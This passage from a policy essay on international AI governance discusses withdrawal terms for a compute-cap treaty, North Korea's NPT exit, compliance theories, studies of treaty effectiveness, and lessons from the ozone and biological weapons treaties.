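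Commentators disagree about what middle powers should do. The LessWrong contributor eva b proposes that they deter every country, superpowers included, from building superintelligence. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, wants AI safety advocates to help these countries pursue their national interests instead of global governance. The two aims partly overlap. The Economist's *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China* advises countries to build data centres so that they could switch to open-weight models if someone cut off their access to other models. A country that could do this would also find it easier to turn away a developer that refused a safety test.

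Some middle powers have more leverage because they supply chips or the machines that make them. Forethought suggests that they could trade continued supply for access to American frontier models. It also raises the idea of letting allies, at a much later stage, destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips but depends on the United States for its defence, so it is unlikely to threaten to withhold supply or destroy data centres.

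### How an agreement ends

Finke looks at an agreement between NATO's members and China that caps the computing power used to train a model. Governments deciding whether to sign will want to know when the cap will be relaxed. An agreement can end because it has achieved its purpose, or because a member wants to leave before it has, and Finke wants a design that makes the first ending more likely. The older treaties in Finke's comparison are little help, because none defines success and most of their exit clauses deal with an unhappy member.

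| Agreement | Duration | Notice to leave | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years, no reason needed | Japan, in 1934 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | 25 years, since made indefinite | Three months, with reasons | North Korea |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months, with reasons | United States, in 2001 |
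| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months, with reasons | Nobody |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Unlimited | One year, after the first four | Nobody |
| START, 1991 | 15 years | Six months, with reasons | Nobody |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, extended by five | Three months, with reasons | Nobody, though Russia suspended it |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | One year, after the first three | United States, twice |
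| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | Unlimited | 12 months, with reasons, and not during a war | Nobody |

(Finke's appendix gives six months for the NPT, but the treaty requires three.)

Finke then considers what could trigger relaxing the cap and finds a weakness in each option. A fixed date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the final year preparing to race. A period without AI incidents is almost as easy to check, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident. Expert agreement that AI had become safe enough would track the danger better, but governments might not accept the experts' judgement.

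The paper therefore recommends putting the cap in place first and settling the conditions later. The cap would last five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for safe further development. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. Any member could also leave over "extraordinary events" with four months' notice.

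The four months are based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement getting enough chips for a large training run and starting to build a data centre, and wants members to be free to respond before it catches up. This protects members from outsiders better than from one another, because a member that leaves may already have its data centres and could start training on the day its notice ends. In the illustration of two rivals, leaving openly brings no gain if the other side can match the leaver by the time the notice ends, so the notice should last at least as long as the other members need to resume training.

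Easy withdrawal makes joining safer, especially for a government unsure how its view of AI will change. But it also makes every member less certain that the others will stay. In the illustration, that uncertainty lowers δ, the value each side places on future cooperation, and so makes cheating more attractive.

A member that leaves can keep what it gained from membership, such as chips it bought while controls were looser, methods for containing dangerous models and knowledge of how inspectors work. Scher and colleagues would require a departing member to give 12 months' notice and surrender its AI infrastructure. This would solve the problem if the member complied, but a superpower determined to leave would be unlikely to hand over its data centres, and one that expected to have to do so might never sign.

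Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI. Even then, a member could argue that circumstances had fundamentally changed, which in narrow cases is a ground for leaving under general treaty law.

### North Korea's 89 days

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, partly because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition of supplying power reactors. In 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium, and the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites. On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave three months' notice that it was leaving. It suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

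Under a deal the following year, North Korea froze its plutonium programme. In return, an American-led group would build it two power reactors and meanwhile deliver 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. The group stopped the oil deliveries in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, saying it had already served 89 days of its notice in 1993.

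Many governments don't accept that the withdrawal was valid, and Finke notes that the United States still considers North Korea in violation of the treaty. The dispute had little practical effect. North Korea kept its reactor and about 8,000 spent fuel rods that inspectors had sealed. The rods held enough plutonium for several bombs. North Korea never got the two power reactors, but it had received years of fuel oil. The Security Council didn't penalise the withdrawal itself, and imposed its first nuclear sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

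North Korea had built the reactor itself, so its membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty hardly explains how it got the bomb. The notice period for withdrawal was meant to give other governments time to react, but they had already used that time to negotiate in 1993. An AI agreement could prevent a state from resuming a suspended notice where it left off by stating that the notice period starts again from the beginning.

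In 2009 the Security Council encouraged suppliers of nuclear equipment to reserve the right to take it back from a country that leaves the NPT. Chip suppliers could write a similar condition into their sales contracts, covering countries that leave an AI agreement. The condition would not work for a trained model's weights, because the country may have copied them long before it gave notice of withdrawal.

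### Help or punishment?

In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments rarely sign treaties intending to break them. They traced most breaches to ambiguous wording, a lack of means, or the time a country needs to change its laws and industry. Sanctions don't address these causes and are expensive and hard to organise, so Chayes and Chayes preferred reporting, clarification and technical help. Scholars call this approach the managerial school.

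George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that governments may comply with most treaties only because most treaties require little more than governments would have done anyway. A deep agreement, which makes a government give up something it badly wants, also creates a strong temptation to cheat, so deeper agreements need harsher punishments. On this view, perfect compliance with a cap on training runs so large that nobody can yet afford them would not show that governments would comply with a stricter cap.

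The managerial view fits breaches like these:

- a ministry that reports an agent's escape late because nobody knew which office to tell;
- a small country that has promised audits but has no qualified auditors;
- a developer that reads "deployment" to exclude an experimental release;
- a government whose chip register is wrong because the chips arrived between two updates.

Help, clearer wording or a new deadline would probably fix these breaches, and punishment would lead governments to report less. But training in how to keep a register wouldn't fix the problem when a government hides 20,000 chips in a smelter and lies about them. The enforcement view fits that case, as well as a secret run above the agreed limit or a refusal to admit inspectors because they would find one.

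When a government repeatedly reports late, it can be hard to tell whether it is disorganised or pretending to be. An agreement could first offer conditional help, as the Montreal Protocol's members did when they supported funding for Russia's factories but restricted its exports. If the government still conceals facts after it has the staff and money to report them, incapacity is no longer a good explanation.

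The disagreement also depends on how tempting it is to race. If *The Manhattan Trap* is right that each side would rather hold back together than race alone, the managerial approach could achieve much, even between the United States and China. If leaders expect a decisive advantage from winning, the enforcement school has the better case but few penalties to match, since lost votes, tariffs and closed markets would be small by comparison. Matching suspension is the only response on the same scale, and it deters only if the other side can resume training before the violator's lead becomes permanent.

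## What the record of past regimes says about success

No available penalty is likely to stop a great power that badly wants to break an AI agreement, so the agreement would have to work mostly for other reasons. Researchers have closely studied a few of the more than 50,000 treaties registered with the UN, and their findings suggest when agreements work without relying mainly on penalties.

### What counts as success

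An agreement can succeed in four ways: governments join it, members comply with it, they behave differently because of it, and the problem gets smaller. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions in richer countries, did fairly well on the first two. Nearly every country joined, although the United States never ratified it and Canada left. All 36 countries that stayed in for the first round of limits met their targets, nine of them by buying emission credits from elsewhere. But emissions in Russia and Ukraine had fallen mostly because heavy industry collapsed after the Soviet Union broke up, and the world emitted about 50% more carbon dioxide in 2012 than in 1990.

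A compliance rate could mislead even more for AI. If 150 governments signed a cap on training runs and only the United States and China had developers able to reach it, the compliance rate would still be nearly 99% if both cheated.

### The selection problem

Governments mostly write and sign treaties they expect to keep. In their 1996 paper on compliance, Downs and colleagues compare them to a school orchestra that rehearses less after a budget cut. If the orchestra switches from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn, it may make no more mistakes than before, and someone who only counts mistakes will conclude that rehearsals don't matter.

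The error can be large. Suppose that 60 of 100 countries would test AI models before release without any treaty. When a treaty requires such tests, those 60 join, along with 20 others, half of which then start testing. Compliance among members is 88% (70 of 80) and no outsider tests its models, so the treaty appears very effective, although it changed the behavior of only ten countries.

Researchers disagree about how to separate the effect of a treaty commitment from governments' reasons for making it. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments mostly kept a promise to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, accounted for governments' reasons for signing, including ones researchers can't observe, and found that the promise itself did little. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied by comparing signatories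 with similar countries that hadn't signed, and still found an effect.

Downs and colleagues argue that deeper agreements need harsher punishments, and illustrate this with a model in which two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. As the tariff cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern is still a reason for caution about starting with an easy AI agreement, because governments that reliably exchange incident reports might not keep to a cap on training.

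### A synthesis of 224 studies

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) is the broadest attempt to measure what treaties change. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. Mathieu Poirier, a member of the team, explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that about 82 of these studies gave enough detail for their results to be combined, and that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

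Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Researchers found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea or security. Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, meaning that a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific penalty such as a fine or expulsion. Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, adds that complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not associated with greater effectiveness.

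This is the most serious evidence against the kind of agreement governments are discussing for AI, which would consist largely of incident reports, inspections and formal questions. The team planned its comparisons by field and by enforcement before seeing the data, in the protocol *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so it didn't choose them to produce a striking result.

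The finding should be given less weight, but not dismissed. The synthesis covers only treaties among more than two countries, so it leaves out the American-Soviet arms treaties and would leave out a US-China agreement on AI. Many of the treaties it does cover also give governments little reason to respond to a violation in kind, which is what makes information useful between rivals. A government that learns of torture in another country gains little by torturing people at home in reply, whereas a government that learns of a secret training run can resume its own.

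Selection affects the design of treaties as well as their membership. Governments may add inspections where they expect cheating, which would make treaties with inspections look less effective than they are. The result on enforcement could be biased in the opposite direction, because governments may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply. Hoffman and colleagues warn that effects vary too much between treaties to be summarized in a single figure.

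Treaties also did better when fewer countries negotiated them. Poirier, quoted in Nautilus, put the favourable number at about five or fewer, which suits an AI agreement that begins with the United States and China. Effects were largest when researchers measured them from the signing of a treaty. Hoffman, writing for Democracy Without Borders, reported much smaller effects from ratification and none from entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave, but governments may also sign when they are already changing course.

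Nobody seems to have repeated the whole synthesis, but studies of particular fields are less uniformly negative. *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* notes that scholars still argue over whether the major human rights agreements changed anything, and that some find improvements under the right conditions. For air pollution in Europe, a study that estimated what countries would have emitted without three protocols suggests that the protocols cut emissions.

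### How often governments provide for disputes

For *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2009), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied what governments put into their agreements. She drew agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security at random from the UN's treaty collection. Trained coders answered more than 500 questions about the text of each one, and a separate group judged what problems the governments had faced. *(Re)discovering the continent* (Koremenos, 2016) reports that the sample eventually reached 234 agreements.

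About half of the sampled agreements provide for settling disputes. Less than a third of the environmental agreements do, while about twice that share of the human rights agreements do. Of the agreements with a formal procedure, 80% also encourage governments to settle informally, and more than half set time limits. Just over half of all the sampled agreements provide for monitoring. Almost half of the economic and human rights agreements include formal punishments, but far fewer security agreements do.

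Half of international agreements lack a dispute resolution clause. Koremenos (2007), in *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions*, found that governments are more likely to include one if they are uncertain about important facts, if members have an incentive to cheat, or if a member may later want to break a promise it made sincerely.

Few agreements have all of these problems, but an AI agreement would. In an earlier version of the sample, with 145 agreements, Koremenos found an incentive to cheat in 27% and serious uncertainty about other members' behaviour in 15%. By that standard, an AI agreement without a dispute procedure would be unusual. She also argues that governments often won't ratify an agreement that lacks the provisions its problems require.

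Her sample can't establish that the clauses work, because it contains only agreements that took effect and records what governments wrote rather than what they did. Guzman's *The Cost of Credibility* explains why governments often avoid binding procedures. A binding procedure deters breaches by increasing the harm to the government that commits one, but when a breach happens anyway, the members as a group can be worse off. Retaliatory tariffs, for example, hurt consumers on both sides. Under an AI agreement, the members could all lose if the race resumed.

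### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known exception to the poor record of environmental treaties. In 1987 its members agreed to halve their use of CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. They have since phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the treaty controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

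A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. DuPont earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs and expected to sell the substitutes. It endorsed international limits in 1986, partly because it feared stricter American rules that would not bind its foreign competitors.

The treaty's estimated benefits also far exceeded its costs. The economist Scott Barrett cites American government estimates from 1988 that compliance would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had been the only country to cut its use of CFCs, it would have gained about $1.4 trillion. In the illustration of two rivals, g would be negative, because each side would want to hold back regardless of what the other did.

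Poorer countries stood to gain less from the Montreal Protocol and faced higher costs, so the members gave them ten extra years to comply and, in 1990, set up a fund to cover those costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The ban on trade with non-members gave countries that exported refrigerators another reason to join. Members could also tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote that bound everyone, without each parliament having to ratify the change. They did so in 1990 and again in 1992, when they moved the end of CFC production in rich countries forward to 1996.

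Some of the early cuts in CFCs would probably have happened without the treaty. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found in 1997 that many countries had cut their emissions further than the treaty required before its limits took effect. The later cuts in China and India are harder to explain this way, since they came after those countries received funding.

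Cheating could also be detected. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. The next year, other scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities closed illegal factories, and emissions soon fell.

The method doesn't transfer easily. In August 2025, talks on a plastics treaty collapsed for the second time after governments failed to agree on the basics in 12 days, according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*. Plastics have thousands of uses and far more producers than CFCs had.

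### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and now has nearly 190 members. They promise not to develop, produce or keep biological weapons, but no international body checks whether they comply. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug company, and the whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and enough Western scientists found this plausible that the argument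 lasted for years. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

Cheating was easy because the same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. The treaty therefore bans activities according to their purpose, which outsiders can't determine from photographs. The American government had seen little value in biological weapons and gave them up in 1969, three years before signing, so its compliance is another case of selection. The Soviet government evidently expected to gain more from them.

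Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a protocol for inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, arguing that inspectors would miss violations and expose the secrets of its biotechnology companies and defence laboratories. American AI companies could make nearly the same argument against inspections.

Inspectors in Iraq had more success checking records than searching buildings. The UN gave them sweeping powers after the 1991 Gulf War, but Iraq denied for four years that it had made biological weapons. The inspectors then found that it had imported about 40 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. In July 1995, Iraq admitted to an offensive programme.

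### How advanced AI compares

The scores below are rough judgements about an agreement that limits the most powerful models.

| Condition | Ozone chemicals, 1987 | Biological weapons, 1972 | Advanced AI, late 2026 | Score for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | A few large producers | Any state with good microbiologists | A few developers, mostly in two countries | Good, for now |
| Visibility | Air samples reveal cheating | A weapons plant can pass for a vaccine plant | Large data centres are visible, but not what they compute | Mixed |
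| Substitutes | On sale within a few years | Nuclear weapons, for the states that had them | Weaker models for most users, nothing for a state that wants to lead | Poor |
| Gain from cheating | Small | Disputed | Possibly decisive | Poor |
| Speed of change | Slow | Slow at first | Very fast | Poor |
| Private firms | Could profit from the switch | Played little part | Split, and they depend on the product | Mixed |

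AI scores best on the number of actors, because the United States and China hold most of the computing power. Visibility is harder to score, because inspectors could count chips much as they counted Iraq's bacterial nutrients, but would struggle to prove what the chips had been used for.

If the research on safer AI that Canada is funding produced systems as capable as today's, developers could switch to them, as DuPont switched refrigerants. At present, a company that holds back its best model has only an older one to sell. Developers also have much more at stake than DuPont did, since a company like Anthropic gets nearly all its revenue from AI models. Some developers still ask for limits that bind their competitors, as DuPont did, but Meta sees no need for coordination.

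The ozone treaty's members revised their rules unusually quickly, but they still took two or three years between major changes, which would be far too slow for AI.

These conditions aren't equally important. If governments would lose by cheating, as they would have with ozone and as *The Manhattan Trap* argues they would with AI, they could tolerate the other weaknesses. But the American government knew roughly how many skin cancers it would prevent by protecting the ozone layer, and no one can give Trump or Xi a comparable estimate for AI.

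### The case that AI is easier to govern

Frontier models need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest features, and three companies supply nearly all the fast memory. The pathogen for a biological weapon can be grown from a stored sample, but every chip in a data centre has to be manufactured.

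On this view, AI resembles nuclear weapons more than biological ones because inspectors can count chips. A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce and fairly easy to measure. At most ten countries have built nuclear weapons, fewer than many experts feared in the 1960s.

The concentration may not last. American export controls have given China a strong reason to build its own supply chain, and Chinese companies already make AI chips, though less advanced ones. A register based on the sales records of TSMC and Nvidia would miss more of China's chips each year. China might let inspectors into its chip factories, but probably not while the United States uses information about those factories to tighten its controls.

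### The case that it is harder

Better algorithms weaken any limit on hardware. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today will take fewer than 10,000 in a little over two years, few enough to hide from satellites. Better chips would shorten the time further.

In an open race, a developer with 100,000 chips can use the same algorithms as one with 10,000 and stay ahead, so counting chips would still help governments see who leads. But under a cap, nobody is allowed to use the extra chips, so a small hidden site could catch up with the best legal models.

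Open weights create a problem that the ozone treaty never had. After factories stop making CFCs, the chemicals already in the air slowly break down, but copies of a model do not degrade. People who download a copy can also improve it with far less computing power than its developer used. Hardware controls can delay the next dangerous model, but they do little about one that is already public.

AI's military value may be the hardest obstacle. DuPont's refrigerants had little military value, whereas armed forces want AI to find targets, break into networks and plan operations, often using the same chips and models as civilian companies. An agreement that exempted military work would leave many chips off the register, and one that included it would require the United States and China to open some of their most secret sites to inspection. Neither has done this for biological research, which matters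 much less to their armed forces.

Limiting AI training also gets harder with time, because each lower cap would restrict more companies. The members of the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, could tighten its limits on ozone-depleting chemicals because substitutes had made each cut cheaper.
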